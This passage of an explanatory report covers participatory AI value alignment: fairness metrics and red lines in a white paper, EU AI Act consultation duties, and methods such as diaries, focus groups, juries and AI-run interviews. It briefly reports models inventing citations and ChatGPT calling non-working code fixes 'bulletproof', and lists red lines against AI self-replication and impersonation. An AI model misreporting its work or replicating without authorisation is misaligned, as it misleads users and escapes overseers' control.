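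Moving from norm to requirement involves more choices. The council suggests measuring fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A common rule of thumb, taken from American employment regulation, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 600 in the first and 450 in the second would repay. Suppose also that the system predicts perfectly, so the bank approves exactly those people. The ratio is then

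$$\frac{450/1000}{600/1000} = 0.75$$

This system makes no mistakes and satisfies all three of the fairness conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues considered, yet it fails the test. The bank could reach 0.8 by approving 30 more people in the second group, all of whom would default. It could also reach 0.8 by refusing 38 people in the first group who would have repaid, but that would help nobody in the second group. The ratio can't be used to decide whether a bank should compensate for differences in people's ability to repay, or at whose expense, because that depends on what lenders owe society.

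Stakeholders may also disagree about what information should count. In *AI value alignment*, an article accompanying the white paper, Larsen and Dignum point out that some societies link creditworthiness to community trust and social standing, while others consider only a person's own financial behaviour. Someone with no bank history who has paid into a village savings club for ten years might want the system to consider those payments, while her neighbour might strongly object to letting village opinion affect his mortgage.

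The council recommends validating the system by analysing the same audits and metrics specified in the requirement. This can show that the system meets the chosen standard, but not that the bank chose the wrong one. The council's healthcare example is better in this respect, because it includes surveying patients and checking whether the system supports different ways of making decisions, such as involving the family.

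The white paper also recommends the "glass box", a method that Dignum and others proposed in 2019. It turns norms into explicit rules for a system's inputs and outputs. For example, the bank could block any application form that includes ethnicity and raise an alarm whenever the approval ratio falls below 0.8. Continuous monitoring of this kind can at most guarantee adherence to the rules that somebody thought to write, although the council believes it can guarantee adherence to values. A form that omits ethnicity but includes a postcode that closely tracks it would pass the first check.

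### Red lines

A red line is a limit that a system must not cross, whatever trade-offs its developers make elsewhere. The council's examples include discriminatory practices and autonomous decisions that could harm people without human oversight. Larsen and Dignum add impersonating humans, replicating without authorisation, and breaking into other AI systems. The council wants some red lines to apply worldwide and others to suit particular places and uses.

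It recommends eight steps for setting local red lines. Suppose the bank considers a rule that its system may never refuse a loan without human review. The bank would first assess the risks of automatic refusals, then reach consensus on the rule with stakeholders. Before release, it would test whether the system ever refuses anyone by itself, document how the rule works, and make people responsible for enforcing it. After release, it would monitor the system in real time so that staff could intervene, commission regular independent audits, and update the rule with stakeholders as technology and values change.

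A red line can be non-negotiable for an AI system even though stakeholders negotiate what it should be, just as a speed limit binds drivers even though legislators can change it. The council's assumption that stakeholders will agree is a problem, because the eight steps provide no way to decide if, for example, applicants want human review and shareholders refuse to pay for it.

Some of the examples also lack a definite boundary. The perfect credit-scoring system crosses a red line if discrimination means unequal approval rates, but not if it means unequal error rates.

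Lawmakers have to be more exact. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, starting on 2 December 2026. Explaining its scope took more than three pages. A company breaks the rule if it releases a system intended for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. For intimate images, the ban covers realistic depictions but not cartoonish ones.

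### What the white paper leaves open

The council says that systems should follow local social norms only if those norms do not violate universal human values or the law. But it does not say what to do when universal values and national law conflict. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an expression of universal values, and Thailand's law against insulting the monarch as one that AI systems must obey. A chatbot asked to criticise the Thai king might be unable to respect both that law and the Declaration's right to free expression.

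The council is vaguer about who decides. It asks what level of bias would be acceptable for certifying a system as fair, and says that validating alignment requires "societal agreement". It does not explain who would speak for society, or how anyone would know that society had agreed. It makes the people who design, develop and deploy the system responsible for enforcing red lines, which in practice lets the bank make the final decision. It also recommends consulting stakeholders "continuously", but does not suggest a minimum frequency, a method for choosing them, or a duty to explain why their advice was rejected.

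The guide could have told each organisation to publish its own timetable, since a short guide for every industry could hardly set one that suited both a hospital and a car manufacturer.

The white paper also offers no evidence that its process works. Its examples from healthcare, credit scoring and driving are illustrations. It reports no organisation that tried the process, and no comparison with an organisation that did not. It is useful mainly as a checklist of decisions that an organisation should make openly.

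### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including ones that assess people's credit. Under Article 27, public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users of AI in banking and insurance must assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it.

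The European Commission's *Article 27* requires an assessment to cover how the organisation will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, how the system might harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation must send the results to a supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

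A bank completing the assessment does not have to speak to anyone the system might affect. Only the European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and do not create duties. The bank could therefore complete the assessment from its own files, listing self-employed people as an affected group and wrongful refusal as a possible harm, without asking any self-employed people whether it had missed something.

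The rest of the Act is similar. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues searched its 180 recitals for 15 words or phrases connected with participation, which matched 101 recitals, and read the other 79 by hand. They found 12 recitals that proposed some involvement of the people who use a system or are affected by it. Eight were about informing people and five were about consulting or involving them, and one of the 12 did both. None suggested collaborating with people or giving them power over a decision.

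Ullstein and colleagues then compared these recitals with the binding articles. Most of the corresponding articles kept the duty to inform. For example, employers must tell workers that a high-risk system will be used on them. But the articles on managing risk and assessing impacts do not mention participation. Only Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly promotes it.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential to the impact assessments. It recommends that the European Commission consult stakeholders about the questionnaire that organisations will use to complete them. If the questionnaire included questions about whom organisations had consulted and what they had changed as a result, those that had consulted nobody would have to admit it to the authority.

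None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed those for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without assessing its impact under Article 27.

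The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. They also say that consultations with stakeholders revealed a need for further changes. ECNL, a European civil society organisation, objects in its analysis *AI Omnibus* that legislators made these changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

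The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, goes further than the AI Act on this point. Under Article 35, which Ullstein and colleagues quote, an organisation assessing the impact of its data processing "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", but only "where appropriate". That qualification lets organisations avoid consulting people, and those that do consult can still reject the views they receive. However, a bank that needs both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment could use one consultation for the two, since the AI Act allows the second to build on the first.

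### Voluntary methods and certificates

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. The treaty binds the states that join it, and under it risk assessments should consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights may be affected. An accompanying method, HUDERIA, is voluntary guidance that helps governments and companies assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A stakeholder engagement process is one of its main parts, so it gives affected people a clearer role than Article 27 does.

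The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It advises organisations to collect feedback from people outside the team that built a system and take it into account. Ullstein and colleagues see the framework as part of a broader push for stakeholder engagement, but note that it creates no legal incentive. They also mention a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025 that would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders when assessing an algorithm's impact.

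ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and the white paper recommends it as a route to organisational change. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets it. To be certified, the company must identify the outside parties with an interest in its AI systems, work out what they need, and assess how the systems could affect individuals and society. It can do all of this without talking to the people concerned. A certificate shows that the company has a suitable management system, but it doesn't show whether the people affected by its products find the results acceptable.

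| Text | Legal force | Must organisations consult affected people? |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum white paper | None | No, but it recommends continuous involvement |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Binding, from December 2027 | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Recital 96 | Explains the law | No, but they "could" |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Voluntary codes | No, but it encourages participation |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Binding | Yes, "where appropriate" |
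| HUDERIA | Guidance | No, but engagement is part of the method |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | No, but it recommends outside feedback |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | No, but they must identify interested parties' needs |

Organisations can still involve stakeholders when they carry out the AI Act's binding duties. Ullstein and colleagues identified 29 passages in the Act where stakeholders could supply something that a company's own team lacks. Many of these passages leave a judgement open, such as what level of accuracy is "appropriate" or how much remaining risk is "acceptable".

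Other requirements concern knowledge that a company may not have. The Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and to suit the place where people will use the systems. To show how participation could help, Ullstein and colleagues describe a machine translation project in which more than 400 people from at least 20 countries, without formal training, produced new datasets and benchmarks for over 30 African languages. Researchers could not have done this alone, because few of those languages had enough translated text to train a system on.

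## Finding the people affected and learning their expectations and fears in small groups

A bank or hospital that consults people has to decide whom to ask and how, and both choices affect what it learns. If a hospital puts a form about waiting times on its website, it will hear mostly from people who are well enough to fill it in, and only about matters that somebody thought to include.

### Mapping stakeholders

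Value sensitive design is a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects. The information scientist Batya Friedman described it in 1996, and others have developed it since. Designers first list the direct and indirect stakeholders and the values at stake. They then question or observe the stakeholders and examine which features of the system support or obstruct their values. These steps can be done out of order, because an interview may reveal a group that the list left out.

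The direct stakeholders of the hospital's X-ray software are easy to list. Designers can find many of the indirect ones by following a scan through the building and asking who waits longer, who has to explain the wait and who deals with the consequences. That leads them to the man with the broken rib, a patient whose collapsed lung the software misses, the nurse who faces angry relatives, and the ambulance crew who cannot hand over their next patient.

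The hospital can't interview everybody, so it has to put people into groups. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) warns that coarse groups hide important differences, while designers can keep subdividing fine ones forever. "Patients" is too coarse here, because the software moves some patients forward by moving others back. But if the hospital divided its patients by five age bands, two sexes, ten languages, twenty complaints and three shifts, it would have 6,000 groups. The paper recommends grouping people by what they value and revising the groups over time. The hospital won't know what people value until it asks them, so it could start by grouping them by how the software affects them.

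### The all-affected principle

A stakeholder map shows whom a system affects, but not who should have a say in it. Some democratic theorists connect the two through the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) gives its simplest form, that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. This differs from the usual view that democratic authority belongs to the citizens of a territory. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) attributes the principle's appeal to the intuition that people without a say are subject to forces they can hardly control. The principle seems well suited to AI systems, whose effects often cross borders and reach people who are not the developer's customers.

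The principle is difficult to apply. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects, and whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones. The first question is a problem for the hospital because nobody knows in advance who will break a rib.

The philosopher Robert Goodin discusses a deeper problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. Suppose the hospital is choosing between the X-ray software and a second radiologist for the night shift. If it buys the software, some patients with minor injuries will wait longer. If it hires the radiologist, the money may come from the physiotherapy budget, and stroke patients will lose sessions. The hospital therefore can't identify the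 affected group until it has decided, although it was supposed to consult that group first. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means almost everybody.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of a decision-making group. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter in the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, proposes a narrower version based on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination.

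Another option is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people bound by the laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle alone would be a poor guide to who has a stake in AI, because many indirect stakeholders suffer the effects of rules that do not bind them. One example is the owner of a website that an AI agent finds a way around.

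These arguments are mainly about who should vote. Someone choosing interviewees doesn't need to define exactly who counts as affected, and can use the all-affected principle to look for omissions. If the hospital's list includes nobody who might wait longer because of the software, the list needs changing, whichever version of the principle is right.

The people on the list don't all need equal weight. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) gives the example of a community where most people want a heavily polluting factory by a river, but those living at the site would suffer badly from it. A simple vote would favour the factory. The hospital has a similar reason to speak to a disproportionate number of the patients who could lose most.

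### Models without a bounded community

The X-ray software has a set purpose and is used in a particular place, where the patients it affects can be found. A foundation model, which a developer trains on very broad data so that other people can adapt it to many tasks, has no single purpose, place of use or group of affected people. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far the people affected can shape a model that is meant for almost every use. They attribute the ceiling partly to a few companies' control of these models, but think it would remain if a university or an open-source community built the model instead, because participation depends on people's knowledge of a particular setting.

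If a developer asked a high-school teacher whether a language model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions, she would have to imagine situations far from her own work. If the developer asked about a tutoring tool for her classroom, she could describe the pupil who copies every answer and the one who gives up after a single mistake.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two further layers above the foundation model. In the "subfloor", organisations in one field, such as clinical care, would share data, audits and rules. At the "surface", people in a particular place would decide whether and how to use a particular tool.

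One example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and summarises them for the medical record. A single clinic would have too few recordings of less common dialects to test the software on them properly, and the developer of a general model may not know which errors are dangerous in medicine. Patients' organisations could pool recordings from their communities and decide which risks to audit. An organisation in a mainly Black community might choose maternal health, for example, and ask Black midwives what could go wrong. A hospital could then use these audits when discussing with its patients whether to use the software at all.

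Suresh and colleagues discussed each case with an expert in the field, but the cases are hypothetical. They do not settle where one field ends and another begins, or who is responsible when a fault in the foundation model harms somebody at the surface. Some behaviour matters in every field. A clinic and a bank both need a model that reports its own actions truthfully, and it would make little sense for each field to set its own standard for this. Suresh and colleagues accept that participation in the foundation model has a place, but think it is not enough by itself.

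### When organisations speak for the people affected

Much of the work in the subfloor would fall to unions, charities and advocacy groups, which can do some things that individuals can't. Suresh and colleagues point out that a single journalist has little power to object when a developer trains a model on her articles, but a union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate a licence for all its members. Participation also takes time and energy that people already at a disadvantage may not have.

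Expertise is another reason to involve intermediaries. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) observe that people may not need technical or legal knowledge to realise that a system has wronged them, but often need it to make their case. Civil society organisations can supply this knowledge, as can ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and public bodies. In the Netherlands, city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, and municipalities must cooperate with their investigations.

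An intermediary has a stronger claim to speak for people if they can replace its leaders and its interests match theirs. A radiographers' union is a good representative when the hospital discusses workloads, but a worse one on waiting times, because what suits staff may not suit patients. Organisations also tend to form around lasting conditions. People with diabetes have an association, but people who will break a rib next year don't, so the hospital would have to find recent patients and ask them directly. *Envisioning Communities* mentions a compromise called a Diverse Voices panel, which brings members of marginalised groups into an existing policy process. It also warns that researchers can exploit communities if they don't pay participants or keep in touch with them.

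### Interviews and scenarios

Open interview questions let people answer in their own words and give reasons that a questionnaire might not have listed. It helps to begin with their lives instead of the technology. For informal sessions, *Envisioning Communities* recommends questions such as "What do you do currently?"

Asking people directly about their values is less productive than giving them a scenario, a short description of a specific situation, to react to. Values are often tacit, meaning they guide what people do without people being able to state them. For example, a patient asked what he values in an emergency department will probably say "good care".

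Suppose the man with the broken rib tells an interviewer that he was afraid the staff had forgotten him. He may have been worried about his safety, because his condition could have worsened without anyone noticing. He may have thought it unfair that others went first, or felt that the staff owed him an explanation. To find out, the interviewer describes three versions of the same evening:

- He sees a doctor after 70 minutes, but nobody speaks to him before then.
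- He sees a doctor after 100 minutes, and a nurse checks his breathing every half hour.
- He sees a doctor after 100 minutes, and a screen explains why other patients are going first.

If he chooses the nurse and says an explanation is no use to someone who can't breathe, the main value behind his fear is safety, which suggests the norm that staff should keep checking patients the software has moved back. If he chooses the screen, the value is closer to respect, and the norm might be that patients should know why they are waiting.

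Both norms concern what the staff do around the software, so the hospital would probably have missed them if it had asked only about the software's accuracy. The interviewer should read the norm back to him, in case he meant something else. Other patients may disagree with him. If the software missed a woman's collapsed lung, her family might object to letting software decide the order at all.

The scenarios can help people answer, but they can also steer their answers. None of the three versions adds more doctors, for example, so the interviewer should let people reject all three. People may also hold back in front of someone with power over them. Herrmann and colleagues note that in cultures with strong hierarchies, authority figures often filter what designers hear, and the needs of lower-level users remain unspoken. A patient may be just as guarded with a doctor who will treat him next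 week, so an interviewer from outside the hospital would be better.

### Misalignment diaries

Interviews also depend on memory, and people soon forget small irritations. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) used diaries to record these as they happened. The participants were 12 researchers from fields including machine learning, design and the humanities, who all used language models as research assistants. During the two weeks before a workshop, they noted occasions when a response did not fit the situation, including what they had asked for and why, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

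The participants then met in four groups of three, with one group in person and three online, for about three hours. Each participant presented two diary entries. The group discussed what had happened, why it mattered and what value was at stake, without a list of values to choose from. Each group then picked one kind of misalignment and described what it wanted instead. To get beyond rewording their prompts, participants chose images that showed how they wanted to work with a model, and used them to sketch new controls.

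Participants experienced misalignment mainly as unexpected responses and breakdowns in a task or conversation, and less as abstract ethical violations. Some models invented authors and quotations. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another said ChatGPT called its code fixes "bulletproof" when they did not work. A third, who was planning research on mental health, had decided not to involve people in crisis, and the model suggested that this made the study less faithful to lived experience. A few participants reported no misalignment at all.

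The values behind these complaints included research integrity, intellectual humility and care for other people. Arzberger and colleagues found that participants rarely mentioned such values explicitly, and that the values became visible through breakdowns. This is a good argument for diaries, because hardly anybody would list "geographical balance" among their values, but a historian notices when a reading list about a worldwide movement covers only one country.

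The workshops also produced ideas that a developer would not find in its chat records. One participant proposed a world map showing which places an answer drew on, with a compass for changing the focus. Another wanted a daily limit on use. Several groups thought that not using the model was a legitimate response to misalignment, and one participant had no interest in learning to write better prompts. A company that studied only how users correct its model would overlook people who had stopped using it.

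The study has clear limits. Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks, and researchers are more used than most people to analysing their work. Even these participants struggled to connect misaligned responses to values, and values to features. The images came with labels describing actions, so some of the participants' vocabulary may have come from the organisers. A diary also contains only what its author notices, so an invented reference that nobody checks won't appear in it. At the hospital, radiologists could keep a diary of marks that surprised them, but a patient who has never heard of the software could record only that he waited.

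### Focus groups and the STELA study

In a focus group, several people discuss the same material with a moderator. They hear reasons they had not considered and have to explain their own. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used focus groups in *STELA* to write rules for chatbots. Most of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which makes chatbots. STELA was an early attempt, conducted between December 2022 and March 2023, but it remains useful because the article describes each step from conversation to rule.

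The researchers chose four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on abusive speech against each group suggested themes. For each theme, the researchers had a language model generate hundreds of conversations in which a user tries to provoke a chatbot into an inappropriate answer. They picked six to ten conversations for each session, avoiding plainly harmless or very offensive ones because borderline cases would give people more to discuss.

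Forty-four people took part in eight 90-minute video sessions, two for each community, and received $150 each. Before their session, they rated how appropriate the conversations were on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed each conversation with a professional moderator and rated it again anonymously. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that an answer seemed judgemental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules, which left 38, and outside experts checked these against what participants had said.

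In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia wanted a scholarship. The chatbot told him he was probably eligible, but when he mentioned his five years of work, it said he was not. Participants thought it had jumped to a conclusion that might discourage him from applying. One said it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and sent him to someone who could.

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with those that developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. The table gives the share of each set's entries that fell into five of these categories.

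| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

Participants did not necessarily care less about harm than developers did. The researchers had left out the most offensive conversations, and participants discussing scholarships had no reason to mention weapons. One broad rule may also matter more than ten narrow ones. It is clearer that people in all four communities wanted impartial answers, while two of the three developers had no rule in that category.

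*CALMA* (2025), a later paper on choosing values for language models, points out that STELA relied on conversations that researchers had selected and themes they had defined in advance. The STELA researchers partly addressed this by asking each community's first group what was missing and adding the answers to the second group's material. But participants did not talk to the chatbot themselves or propose rules, and they did not have to reach agreement. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully participatory nor fully deliberative.

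Focus groups can also go wrong when one person talks too much. STELA's moderator made sure that people took turns, and the anonymous second rating let quiet participants disagree with the group. Comparing the two ratings can show that people moved towards a confident speaker's view, but not whether they were persuaded or just gave in. Moderators also influence the discussion. STELA's moderator was an expert on language models who helped to write the discussion guide and explained the technology to participants. This prevented misunderstandings, but the person who explains a technology also affects what people think is worth discussing. Replacing the moderator with software doesn't remove this influence, since somebody still has to write its instructions. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Ganguly and Moats, 2024) lists a project by the news organisation Rappler that tried both AI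 and human moderators.

### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury has to answer a question, unlike a focus group, which can end with its members still disagreeing. Organisers usually select one or two dozen people by lot, adjusting the draw so the jury resembles the population. Over several days, the jurors hear and question witnesses, discuss the evidence and make recommendations with reasons.

This format suits trade-offs that people can't judge well without information. The hospital could ask a jury how many false alarms it should accept to find one more collapsed lung early. The jurors might hear from a radiologist, a statistician, the man with the broken rib and the family of the woman whose collapsed lung the software missed. They would then know more than a passer-by when they answered, and would rely less than the man on a single experience.

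However, the organisers choose the question and the witnesses. Jurors who are asked where to set a threshold may never discuss whether the hospital should have hired another radiologist. A random draw can also leave out small groups. If 2% of local people are deaf and the organisers make no special provision for them, a jury of 18 has about a 70% chance of including no deaf people.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried using AI to fill such gaps. Their tool transcribed a discussion live and generated comments from the point of view of relevant people who were absent. They tested it in a 19-person student assembly on making their campus more sustainable. Participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered, but its comments were sometimes too general, and they worried about relying on it too heavily. An invented deaf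 patient might remind a jury to ask how the hospital calls people from the waiting room. But she is better understood as a prompt for the jury than as a representative, because no real deaf person would have chosen her or be able to correct her.

### Participatory system mapping

Patients can describe a long wait without knowing which part of the hospital caused it. In participatory system mapping, people in different positions draw the organisations, tools and procedures around a system and the connections between them. Their maps can show where a safeguard is missing, or where everyone assumes somebody else is checking.

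De Troya and colleagues applied this to a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They studied one of its 18 active systems, a tool called Avola that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops, where each received a large printed map, based mainly on the register, and 11 questions. Participants spent 40 minutes adding to their maps alone and another 40 comparing maps with others.

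Each group noticed different things. The municipal employees added the political bodies that commission and approve such systems. The civil society participants added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the courts, and asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments and whether the assessments covered the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One described the contact between citizen and caseworker as "the only human connection" on the map, and the other said their work was more about the human interest than about systems.

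The researchers combined the six maps and used the result in a safety analysis. This method starts with a loss people want to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, and identifies the missing or mistaken actions that could cause it. In one scenario, a citizen's records are out of date, so Avola gives the wrong advice. The caseworker trusts the advice because Avola "simply" applies the law, and the citizen loses the money. If the city handles each complaint separately, it may never notice that the same error recurs. The city gave no error rate in its risk assessment, stating that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

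These scenarios describe how harm could occur, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the register alone would not have revealed the gaps, because it listed the city's two impact assessments without giving their findings.

No benefit claimants took part, and none of the municipal participants was a caseworker. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because they were interested in people who could use the register to hold the city to account. That is reasonable for studying a register, but a claimant might have added things professionals don't see, such as a letter she couldn't understand or a neighbour who helped her appeal. The researchers also drew the first map and merged the final ones, so they influenced what counted as part of the system.

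### Finding a concern and counting it

All these studies involved few people, which matters more for some purposes than for others. Suppose a share $p$ of patients has a particular concern, and the hospital picks $n$ patients at random. The chance that at least one of them has the concern is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of patients have a particular concern and all of them would mention it, the chance of hearing it at least once is 46% with 12 people and 90% with 44. A modest number of conversations can therefore uncover fairly rare concerns. If an intimidating moderator or a dominant speaker silences half of those with the concern, the chance with 12 people falls to 26%. None of the three studies selected people at random, so these figures are only a guide to what a small group can do.

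Small groups can't show precisely how common a concern is. If six of 12 randomly chosen patients fear that staff will forget them, the share among all patients could plausibly be from 21% to 79%. A survey of 1,000 patients would narrow that range to about six percentage points, but only if the questionnaire included the fear, which somebody would first have to hear about from a patient.

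## Asking large populations through surveys and AI-run interviews

Interviewing 1,000 patients would let the hospital learn what they fear and how many share each fear, but hour-long interviews would take one interviewer about six months. Some AI developers now use their own models as interviewers, which makes tens of thousands of conversations affordable. However, the people who agree to talk may not resemble those who don't, and the software may miscount what they say.

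### How an AI-run interview works

Anthropic has built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, in which its chatbot Claude interviews people. Anthropic (2025) first tested the tool on 1,250 professionals recruited through websites that pay people for small online tasks.

As Anthropic describes the process, researchers first define a study's questions and goals. Claude drafts an interview guide, which the researchers edit and approve. Claude then interviews each participant by text in the participant's language, which took 10 to 15 minutes in the test. Everyone gets the same main questions, but the follow-ups depend on the answers. If someone wants AI to deal with their email, Claude may ask what that would make possible, and the person may say they want more time with their family. Claude then sorts the transcripts by theme and picks out quotations, while researchers check and interpret the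 results.

Sorting open answers into categories is called coding, and models make mistakes at it. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared a model's coding of survey answers with coding by humans, and revised its instructions to the model until the two agreed 89% of the time. Small error rates matter most for rare concerns. If 4% of interviewees fear losing control of AI, and a model correctly identifies 90% of them but also wrongly marks 3% of everyone else, the reported share will be about 6.5%. Interviewing more people would not reduce that error.

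### Three ways of choosing people

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection because the pollster chooses whom to approach at random, for instance by drawing addresses. Some people refuse, and they may still differ from those who answer.

A quota-based online panel starts with people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster invites them until it has enough people of each age, sex and so on, then gives extra weight to groups that are still too small. The sample will resemble the population in the characteristics the pollster chose, but not necessarily in others, such as how comfortable people are with computers.

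For its largest interview study, Anthropic spent one week in December 2025 inviting everyone who had held a personal Claude account for at least two weeks, and it interviewed whoever accepted. The resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to the aggregator Particle News, Anthropic had collected 112,846 responses and used Claude to filter them.

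The worldwide totals therefore reflect where the Claude users who agreed to be interviewed live. About 23,000 interviewees were in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has a far larger population. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America, so a different mix of regions would have produced different totals.

### What Claude users hope for and fear

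Claude asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Anthropic had Claude assign each answer to one main category. The most common was professional excellence (18.8%), which meant leaving routine tasks to AI and concentrating on harder ones. Personal transformation (13.7%) was second and included self-understanding, better health and companionship. Life management (13.5%), free time (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%) followed.

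Claude later asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". This time an answer could fall into more than one category. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%), loss of thinking skills (cognitive atrophy, 16.3%), and weak governance (14.7%). People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% raised none.

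These figures depend on what the software searched for. In a separate analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic had Claude search the full transcripts, not just the answers about concerns, for people who said that unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions. Claude identified 37% of interviewees, ten percentage points more than before.

People's hopes and fears were also linked in the interviews. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A questionnaire that asked about both could have found the same link, but it would have revealed less about how the harm happens. One South Korean interviewee fell out with a friend, confided in Claude instead of talking to the friend, and believed this ended the friendship.

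### What the American public fears

The Anthropic Public Record is a survey series that also includes people who never use AI. For the first wave, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel for Anthropic (2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025. From a list of 20 possible harms, respondents chose those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic found that 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves), and 52% about misinformation.

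Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. No other institution in the survey scored lower; the federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic's percentages generally count people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question in the total, so the other 85% did not all express distrust.

The lowest-ranked fear was an AI system "going rogue", which 27% worried about, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. The table compares this ranking with the one from the interviews, matching categories as closely as their descriptions allow.

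| Fear | Claude users who raised it | Americans who were worried |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI | 26.7% (1st) | Not among the five most common |
| Effects on jobs | 22.3% (2nd) | 64% (1st) |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% (4th) | 56% (2nd) |
| Misinformation | 13.6% (6th) | 52% (3rd) |
| AI beyond human control | 6.7% (13th) | 27% (last) |

### Why the rankings differ

Some of the difference comes from who answered. Among Claude users who complained that AI's unreliability impeded decisions, 79% had experienced this themselves. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all.

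But the format of the question probably affects the percentages more. Among the North American Claude users, 24.6% raised jobs or the economy, which is 29 points below the figure for daily AI users in the Public Record. One group includes Canadians and the other includes people who use different chatbots, but both consist of AI users, mostly in the same country, so one group is unlikely to be half as worried as the other. People who see "job loss" on a list can recognise a worry they would not have thought to mention. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a follow-up to the interviews, acknowledges that its measures depend on what people happened to bring up, and recommends checking them with structured surveys.

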